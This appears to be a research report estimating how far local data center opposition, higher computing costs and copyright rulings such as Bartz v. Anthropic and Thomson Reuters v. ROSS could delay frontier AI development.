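Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause there matters more to frontier developers than one in Maine or New York, because OpenAI alone has large campuses in Abilene and Shackelford County. But a pause delays a data center only if it lasts longer than the other steps the project is waiting for. The projects in ERCOT's first batch are not due to get power until 2028, so a short pause might not change any opening date. The Shackelford County campus is off-grid and does not need a connection.

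### Counting stopped projects

Data Center Watch, run by the company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted totals of stopped projects. The table combines its first report with its *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*. Fortune (2026) gives the number of projects for 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026.

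| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The totals also depend on a few very large projects. The average disrupted project was worth about $3.3 billion in 2025 but $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The number of opposition groups barely grew that quarter, from 833 to 843. One quarter is too short to show that the movement has peaked, especially since the November votes came later.

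Data Center Watch counts a project as "blocked" if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. If the developer later revives the project, it is moved to "delayed". But if the developer proposes a similar project at a different site nearby, that counts as a new project and the first one stays "blocked". The blocked total therefore doesn't distinguish a project that moved a few miles from one that was permanently lost.

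A project is "delayed" if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. This category includes both short and long delays. GI Partners appealed after planners in Santa Clara, California, rejected its data center, and won approval five months later. Its project is on the same list as the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Virginia, which opponents were fighting in at least three lawsuits.

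Opposition may not be the only cause of a delay. Data Center Watch warns that permits, utilities and market conditions also play a part. The firm Sightline Climate studied delays in general and found that 26% of 110 data center projects due to open worldwide in 2025 were late, which it attributed partly to shortages of labor and equipment, according to Latitude Media (2026).

The news service Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, found that local opposition led developers to cancel 2 data center projects in 2023, 6 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, so opponents defeated roughly a quarter of the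 projects they fought.

None of these totals separates frontier training sites from ordinary data centers, so the share meant for frontier training is unknown. It was probably small in the early cases. Data Center Watch doesn't link any of the first 16 projects on its list to training a frontier model. Amazon was behind three of them, and reports suggested Google or Meta might use a fourth.

### What happened to refused projects

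More than three-quarters of the $18 billion in investment that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked came from a single project, which its developer soon replaced. In May 2024 the developer, Tract, withdrew a $14 billion plan near Buckeye, Arizona, after residents objected to tall buildings and noise. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support.

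DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a 195,000-square-foot data center near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a 65,000-square-foot one on the same site, farther from homes and on land that did not need rezoning. Without the Tract and DC Blox projects, the blocked total falls to $3.3 billion, about 5% of the $64 billion in the report's title.

Some projects did end. Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion project by removing data centers from its zoning code. Developers who try another site sometimes fail there too. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion proposal in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, and in October it withdrew another in nearby Burns Harbor. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Compass, one of the two developers of the huge Digital Gateway, has withdrawn even though the project had its rezoning approval.

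Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers often withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a public refusal. The developer then goes to a friendlier county or submits a different design. Large companies keep land in several places for this purpose. If this is common, some of the growth in withdrawals could reflect developers' tactics rather than lost capacity.

#### Frontier sites

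Three cases involve frontier developers directly, and they turned out very differently.

In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. Construction began a few weeks later anyway, Fortune reports.

The AI Now Institute says that xAI, now SpaceXAI, moved a project across the state line to Mississippi after meeting opposition in Memphis. The institute cites a January 2026 news report about a $20 billion data center. Despite the opposition in Memphis, the company expanded Colossus 2 very quickly.

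The third case is the best evidence that opponents can delay a frontier site. Oracle planned to power its New Mexico campus for OpenAI with two gas plants, each designed to stay just under the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other up to 388. In March 2026 they ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle then chose fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

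The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, federal regulators began a longer review that required a study of other routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, which would be at least 18 months late.

Opponents caused this delay by targeting the campus's power supply through air permits, land rights and a pipeline review. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size but can delay it by enough months that it misses important deadlines. The delay will affect OpenAI's models only if its other sites, such as Shackelford County, can't provide the missing computing in time.

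### Stopped and completed capacity

Nearly 6 gigawatts of data centers opened worldwide in 2025, according to Sightline figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The 4.7 gigawatts of projects that Heatmap counts as cancelled because of American opposition equal almost four-fifths of that.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because few of the cancelled projects would have opened in 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. They also think Sightline misses much of the construction under way. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States for 2026, but SemiAnalysis found more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone.

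It makes more sense to compare cancelled projects with other planned ones. Construction Dive reports that the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the American pipeline at 241 gigawatts, with a third in active development. The cancelled 4.7 gigawatts equal about 2% of the whole pipeline, or 6% of the part in active development. The 2% figure probably understates the share of capacity lost, because much of the pipeline will never be built. The 6% figure may overstate it if many of the cancelled projects were themselves speculative.

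The dollar totals are even harder to convert into computing. Two of the projects on Data Center Watch's first list were announced at about $10 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for the fully equipped Colossus 2 implies about $38 billion per gigawatt. At those rates, the $156 billion in projects disrupted in 2025 could represent 4 to 16 gigawatts.

The most direct evidence about near-term capacity comes from SemiAnalysis's forecasts. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its forecast of how much capacity the large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and the small changes don't rule out an effect that the earlier forecasts already included. They are also weak evidence about 2028 and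 later, when the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened.

The Uptime Institute (2026) reports that the property firm CBRE found 6 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in North America's primary markets at the end of 2025, down from 6.4 a year earlier. Local opposition may have contributed to the decline, but so may a lack of grid power, and Rogelberg notes that developers have been moving to rural areas.

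If a quarter of Heatmap's cancelled capacity had been meant for frontier developers and none of it was built elsewhere, they would have lost about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI alone added in 2025. Spread over several companies and several years of planned openings, that would be a modest shortage, and a developer could probably make up for its share by renting capacity or giving customers less computing. It would be much harder for one company to make up for a loss of that size every year.

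## Whether dearer computing slows capability or only raises its price

If the price of computing rises 10%, a developer can spend 10% more or buy about 9% less. Spending more keeps the next model on schedule at a higher cost. Buying less delays the model by only a few weeks, because leading developers add computing so quickly. A limit on how fast they can add capacity could cause a far longer delay.

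### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical 1-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Servers account for about $5.1 billion (60%) of the full annual cost of $8.5 billion. Another $2.5 billion or so pays mainly for networking equipment and the building. Electricity makes up roughly two-thirds of the running costs, but doubling its price would add only about 7% to the full annual cost.

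Other estimates of the power bill don't change this result much. Epoch AI assumes an average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarizes figures from the brokerage Bernstein, assumes 15 cents and gets a bill of about $1.3 billion. Using that bill in Epoch AI's model would raise the yearly cost by 8%.

Shortages can also raise equipment prices. According to the same article, Bernstein attributes about 5% of construction spending to transformers and 6% to generators and turbines. Doubling transformer prices would therefore add only about 5% to construction costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a developer pays about $5 billion to build its own gas plant. At the rate Epoch AI uses to spread building costs over their lifetime, the plant costs $650 million a year. That adds about 8% to the yearly cost if fuel costs as much as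 the grid power it replaces.

### From a price rise to a delay

A simple formula converts a price rise into a delay. Suppose a developer's computing grows by a factor g each year, and the cost of computing then rises permanently by a fraction c. If the developer keeps to its planned budget, it can buy only 1/(1 + c) of the computing it expected to have at any later date. To reach the planned amount it has to grow by a further factor of 1 + c, which takes:

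delay in years = ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

If computing grows fivefold a year, a 10% rise in cost causes a delay of about three weeks, and a doubling causes a delay of about five months.

Fivefold growth a year is at the high end of recent rates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's total computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. The table gives the delay in months at several growth rates.

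| Rise in the cost of computing | Fivefold growth | Threefold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (electricity price doubles) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12 |

The delay from a single price rise doesn't grow over time. A developer that falls three weeks behind its plan in 2027 is still three weeks behind in 2030. If the cost rose by another 10% every year, the developer would lose another three weeks each year. The formula slightly overstates the delay at first, because a developer keeps the chips it bought at the old price.

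### A limit on new capacity

A construction freeze lowers the growth rate itself. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing in January 2027 and expects 400 a year later and 1,600 in January 2029. If a freeze stops all growth during 2027, the developer still has 100 units in January 2028 and reaches every later amount a year late, with 400 in January 2029 and 1,600 in January 2030. To cause the same delay through prices, opponents would have to make computing four times as expensive. If they raised only the price of electricity, it would have to reach about 44 times its present level.

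A freeze that stopped new buildings but let owners refit old ones would cause a shorter delay. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If refits let the developer get that much more computing from its existing power supply, a one-year freeze would delay it by about nine months. The estimate of a full year's delay also assumes that growth resumes at its old rate, but the developer could catch up afterwards by installing chips made during the freeze.

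The delay from a partial limit also accumulates. If annual growth in a developer's computing falls from a factor g to a smaller factor h, the developer falls behind by 1 − ln(h)/ln(g) years for each year the limit lasts. A fall from fourfold to twofold growth delays the developer by six months each year, so after three years it is 18 months behind where it would have been.

Investors have good reason to pay heavily to avoid such delays. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. By Epoch AI's figures, a site of that size spends about $59 million a year on electricity, so a year's delay would cost more than eight years of electricity.

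### Whether developers can simply pay more

The formula assumes a fixed budget, but the leading developers' budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A 10% price rise would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year, and its cash reserves could cover that many times over.

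Lenders have also been willing to fund AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this debt for chips. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Investors demanded 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and is repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

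If lenders charged the higher of those interest rates on the full $38 billion cost of a 1-gigawatt data center, the extra interest would start at about $1 billion a year, well above the electricity bill. Lawsuits or moratoria that frighten lenders could therefore raise a developer's costs by more than a doubling of power prices would. By the formula, though, a 12% rise in costs would still delay the developer by only about a month.

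Some people in the industry think money is already the tighter constraint. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, with the total investment needed by 2030 approaching $7 trillion. It interviewed executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and may find it harder to borrow than the largest companies. But the largest companies also have less cash to spare than they did. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If lenders pulled back, developers could no longer cover higher prices by spending more, and the delays in the table would apply.

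The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. That would delay a developer by just over two months if it was quadrupling its computing each year and didn't raise its budget. OpenAI and Anthropic instead signed contracts for more capacity. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. This favors the view that higher prices make frontier AI more expensive without slowing it. But the test is only partial, because Epoch AI thinks the two companies' own buying probably caused the price increase. They were taking a larger share of a growing supply, which is easier than replacing capacity that a regulator has blocked.

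Leading developers' ability to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing is also limited. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing each year while the total triples, so they use about 80% of it within five years. If their growth then slowed to the world's threefold rate, they would fall about two and a half months further behind their earlier pace each year, even if nobody opposed construction. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Blocked construction would then slow the leaders much more, because they would have little computing left to take from other users.

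### Protecting research during a shortage

Moving computing from customers to research gives a developer only a one-time gain. If the developer splits its computing evenly between the two, as OpenAI did in 2025, the move can at most double its research computing. That replaces six months of expansion when computing grows fourfold a year.

Companies can free some of this computing without turning customers away. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that ChatGPT by default chooses which model answers each question, so a question about the weather doesn't have to go to the most powerful one. Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet its default, and companies limit how much monthly subscribers can use. They had reason to economize. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending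 was not buying enough computing to meet demand.

Training for longer is another option, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time. Developers have already used much of the room to lengthen runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Extending a run from three months to six also delays the model by three months.

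An AI company short of computing can protect its next model by cutting experiments. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its spending on research computing in 2024. If it had lost 30% of its research computing, it could have kept those runs intact by cutting the rest by a third. The next model would have arrived on time, and any delay would have affected later models that depended on the cancelled experiments. So an on-time release soon after a shortage is weak evidence that the shortage did no harm.

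### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect computing with capability. It uses the time horizon, a measure created by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months.

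In their model, the horizon depends on training computing C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve as developers spend computing E on experiments, although new ideas may become harder to find:

horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

F is an unspecified function, and β and λ are positive constants. After a period of adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Computing and the horizon both grew at steady rates over the period, so the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of computing's, and that halving computing's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

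Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with computing in nearly a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after adjusting for the ratio of training data to model size. The gains leveled off slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

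They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which the growth of computing slows around 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If extra computing also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

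Their estimates also help test the price formula. Suppose the cost of computing doubles and the budget stays fixed. With half the training computing and the same algorithms, the horizon is about 27% shorter. At the old rate of progress, developers would need about three months to make that up. If the algorithms also fall behind because researchers can run fewer experiments, the delay is about six months. The price formula also gives six months when computing grows fourfold a year. It is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay from a price rise, and the delay is shorter if algorithms keep improving without extra computing.

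In the model, only computing limits algorithmic research, which favors the view that limiting computing slows AI. The researchers tested this assumption by adding staff to the model. With staff growth unchanged, halving the growth of computing slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems took over much of the staff's work, the workforce could in effect grow far faster, though those systems would also need chips.

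*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, predicts a milder effect. Its authors expect limits on computing to slow progress "somewhat" and think developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They also expect AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

Progress has also become less steady since the slowdown model's data ended. By one reading of METR's revised measurements, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. This may be partly because developers moved more of their computing into reinforcement learning, a shift that will add less growth once such training uses a large share of the total. For now, growth in horizons does not simply track growth in computing, so the forecast delays are best read as illustrations.

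### Whether better algorithms need more computing

A shortage of computing would do limited harm to AI progress if algorithms improved at the same rate regardless of how much computing researchers had. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find where those gains came from.

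In one study, researchers removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the ones tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Even after including other improvements described in the literature, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

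Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the roughly 3,400-fold total gain the researchers could reconstruct.

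A limit on computing would therefore reduce the benefit of existing algorithms. It could also cause researchers to miss new ones, because a method that works best at large scale may look unpromising in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". If they are right, developers can't count on more efficient algorithms to make up for having fewer chips.

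The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The work also doesn't cover reasoning models, which came later and use more computing on each answer. Another estimate equates the switch to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training computing. That gain came from a new method, which supports the argument that researchers can find substitutes for bigger training runs, but reasoning models also cost much more to run.

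Spending patterns suggest that experiments need a lot of computing. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent mostly on experiments, although they could learn from methods that other companies had already tested. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying doesn't remove the need to experiment.

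Even if labs spend a lot on experiments, running half as many might not halve progress, since researchers would cancel the least promising ones first. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives staff about two-thirds of the weight in research and computing one-third. With those weights, halving the computing for experiments while keeping the same staff reduces total research effort by about a fifth. If computing is the only input that matters, the same cut halves research effort. How much research depends on computing rather than staff is probably the largest uncertainty about how much a shortage would slow AI, and the published estimates don't resolve it.

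### Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of how a shortage of computing affects developers who have talent and money. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

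More recent figures suggest a similar or smaller gap. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. They trail by an average of 8 points on the Capabilities Index, which is closer to seven months at the usual rate of progress. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to China's position. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index calls the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, though a small lead in score can still take months to make up.

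If computing were the only difference between Chinese developers and the American leaders, and it grew fourfold a year, a seven-month lag would mean that the Chinese developers had a little under half as much. They may well have much less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centers are much more cost-efficient. Neither comparison measures computing directly. But if Chinese developers had a tenth as much computing as the leaders, the same calculation would put them 20 months behind. A seven-month lag would then mean that they had made up about a year through efficiency, copying or other means, which would support the view that dearer computing only raises the price of capability.

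Chinese developers' lag behind American ones has also not kept growing. If the export controls had held Chinese developers to twofold annual growth in computing while the Americans grew fourfold, the gap would have widened by six months a year, or 18 months over three years. A roughly stable gap looks more like the result of a lasting cost disadvantage than of a strict limit on growth.

One reason may be that the controls never strictly limited Chinese companies' access to chips. ChinaTalk notes that these companies can use chips in Malaysia or smuggle chips into China, and that Washington has lifted its ban on one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200. The comparison also can't show how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, since the developers might have trailed for other reasons.

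Chinese developers could also learn from the American leaders by studying their models, reading published research and avoiding approaches that had already failed. Epoch AI argues that ideas flow in both directions and that copying helps less than people assume, but a company that knows a method works can still skip some of the search for it. If a shortage hit all the leading developers at once, they would have nobody ahead to copy, so the same loss of computing might delay them more than it has delayed China.

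## What copyright judgments can stop

Copyright owners had filed 138 American suits against AI companies by the end of August, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which equals about two weeks of its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic kept its models and continued training new ones. A developer can lose one of these suits and keep developing models with little change, so the effect on frontier AI depends mostly on what a court orders after it finds infringement.

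### The four fair-use factors

To decide whether copying without permission was fair use, judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the copying. Judges ask whether it was commercial and whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose.
2. The nature of the work. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual summary.
3. The amount copied, and whether the purpose justified taking that much.
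4. The effect on the market for the original.

Developers usually copy entire works, including many novels and songs, which counts against them. But a judge who finds the purpose transformative will often accept that training requires the whole text. As The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains, the parties mostly argue about whether training is transformative and whether it harms the market. Judges often decide these questions on summary judgment, a ruling before trial when the important facts are undisputed.

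### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic built a digital library by buying and scanning printed books and by downloading more than 7 million books from pirate websites. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads books, remembers their themes and style, and writes something new.

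Alsup did not excuse the pirated library, because Anthropic had kept those books for unspecified later uses as well as for training. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that Alsup left open whether a company could lawfully download pirated copies for training alone. He ordered a trial on the pirated books, and Anthropic settled before it began. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, after rejecting complaints that it was too small.

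The settlement covers about 482,000 books. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. In return, the authors gave up claims over Anthropic's conduct up to August 25, 2025, but not over what its models produce. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

A developer can comply with Alsup's ruling by buying the books it trains on. At an illustrative $20 each, one copy of each of the 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement. The ruling therefore penalizes a cheap way of collecting data but still allows a slightly more expensive one.

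### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors who had sued over its Llama models. He agreed that the training was highly transformative but thought developers would often lose such cases because of market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce thousands of new ones, and readers who buy those may buy fewer of the originals, even if the model never copies a sentence. Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that this would happen to their books.

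Alsup had rejected the same concern. He thought authors could no more object to competition from a model's users than to schools teaching children to write well. The judges disagree about whether copyright protects an author only from copies and close imitations, or also from a flood of competing works that copying made possible. The four factors don't settle this, and a higher court may have to.

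Even under Chhabria's approach, owners have to prove the harm. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics tried to do so before Judge Eumi Lee in October 2026. Their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic replied that demand for the publishers' lyrics had not fallen. The requests show that people use Claude to write lyrics, but a birthday song for a colleague probably doesn't replace a commercial recording. Sales data from before and after the models appeared would be better evidence, especially for the kinds of writing that models imitate most easily.

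### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against ROSS Intelligence, an AI start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion. Thomson Reuters declined to license its content, so ROSS hired a contractor that used headnotes to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. ROSS trained its search tool on the memos.

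On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. It found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS and Westlaw both used them to help lawyers find relevant law.

ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes. Courts have sometimes allowed such intermediate copying, for example when a programmer has to copy software to make another program work with it. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the judges replied that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." They said ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free, but chose the headnotes because that was easier.

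This reasoning could hurt frontier developers whether or not they say they need a particular newspaper's articles. A developer that says it could manage without the articles weakens any claim that it needed to copy them, while one that says it could not helps the newspaper argue that they are valuable training data.

The Third Circuit also found harm in two markets. ROSS's tool competed with Westlaw, and the copying deprived Thomson Reuters of the chance to license headnotes as training data. The second finding could help many other copyright owners, but it may be circular. If training is fair use, nobody needs a license, so the owner has no licensing income to lose. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training licenses as a harm for roughly this reason. The Third Circuit accepted that harm in a case where the use was barely transformative, and according to National Law Review, it is an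 open question whether it would count against a generative model.

In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The tool could only return existing passages from judicial opinions, whereas models such as Claude and ChatGPT can produce original text. Mondaq concludes that the ruling doesn't decide whether training such models on books is fair use. The ruling also doesn't bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing the largest cases.

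ROSS no longer operates, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes. It announced its closure in December 2020, a few months after Thomson Reuters sued, and said the suit had left it unable to raise money. Copyright litigation can therefore stop an AI company years before any judgment if the company is small and its investors are nervous. A developer that can borrow tens of billions of dollars is much less vulnerable to this.

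### The OpenAI cases and the appeals

The New York Times, other news organizations and a group of authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 both sides asked him for summary judgment. The publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles, while OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both counts could be right, because the first covers articles copied for training and the second covers copies that reached users.

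The publishers have stronger evidence of market harm than the authors had in Kadrey. In documents made public in September, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described the company's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to two publishers' sites 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. Lawyers disagree about how much this evidence damages the fair use defense.

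Some of the evidence concerns chatbots that look up and summarize current articles. A developer can change or remove that feature without retraining the underlying model. If Stein found that summaries of current news replace visits to newspaper websites, he would still have to decide whether training on old articles was fair. The Justice Department has told him that AI training is transformative.

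A judgment may also come too late to affect current models. Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*, an automated summary, says that Stein limited the authors' case to models from GPT-3 through GPT-4o mini and struck references to GPT-5 and its successors. If that is accurate, the authors would get damages for past copying if they won, but would need further litigation to reach the models OpenAI sells now.

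Stein had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In the lyrics case, Lee held two hearings in October without deciding. She seemed open to Anthropic's defense at the first, but called its arguments "slippery" at the second (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The artists' suit against the image company Stability AI is set for trial in April 2027.

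No appeals court has yet taken up the main question. The Kadrey plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal early, but a scorecard by the law professor Contreras (2026) listed no such appeal at the end of July. Weld (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on December 4 the appeals court in New York revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles. Those claims are separate from fair use. The ROSS appeal was decided about 19 months after the trial judge's ruling. If Stein ruled in January 2027 and an appeal took equally long, the decision would come in August 2028, and the Supreme Court could add another year.

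### Europe and India

European countries have no general fair-use defense. European Union law instead lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. A separate exception covers scientific research. In 2024 a Hamburg court relied on it to rule that the nonprofit LAION could copy a photograph while building a dataset that developers used to train image models.

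In November 2025 two courts took nearly opposite views of what a trained model contains. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court concluded that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. It held that the text-mining exception did not allow these copies, ordered OpenAI to stop and found it liable for damages. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. Both were first-instance rulings, which higher courts can change.

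Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in Britain. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some national training claims by training abroad. In a suit by the Indian news agency ANI, however, the Delhi High Court rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no power over training on foreign servers, because the alleged copying began with access to works from India and ended with answers to Indian users. In July 2026 the court nevertheless refused to restrict OpenAI while the case continued, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026).

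### What a developer pays if it loses

American law offers a winning copyright owner two measures of damages. The first, actual damages, covers the owner's losses plus any profit the infringer made from the copying. Losses and profit are both hard to prove for one book among millions. If the loss is the price of a copy or a modest license, the award could be a few dollars or a few thousand.

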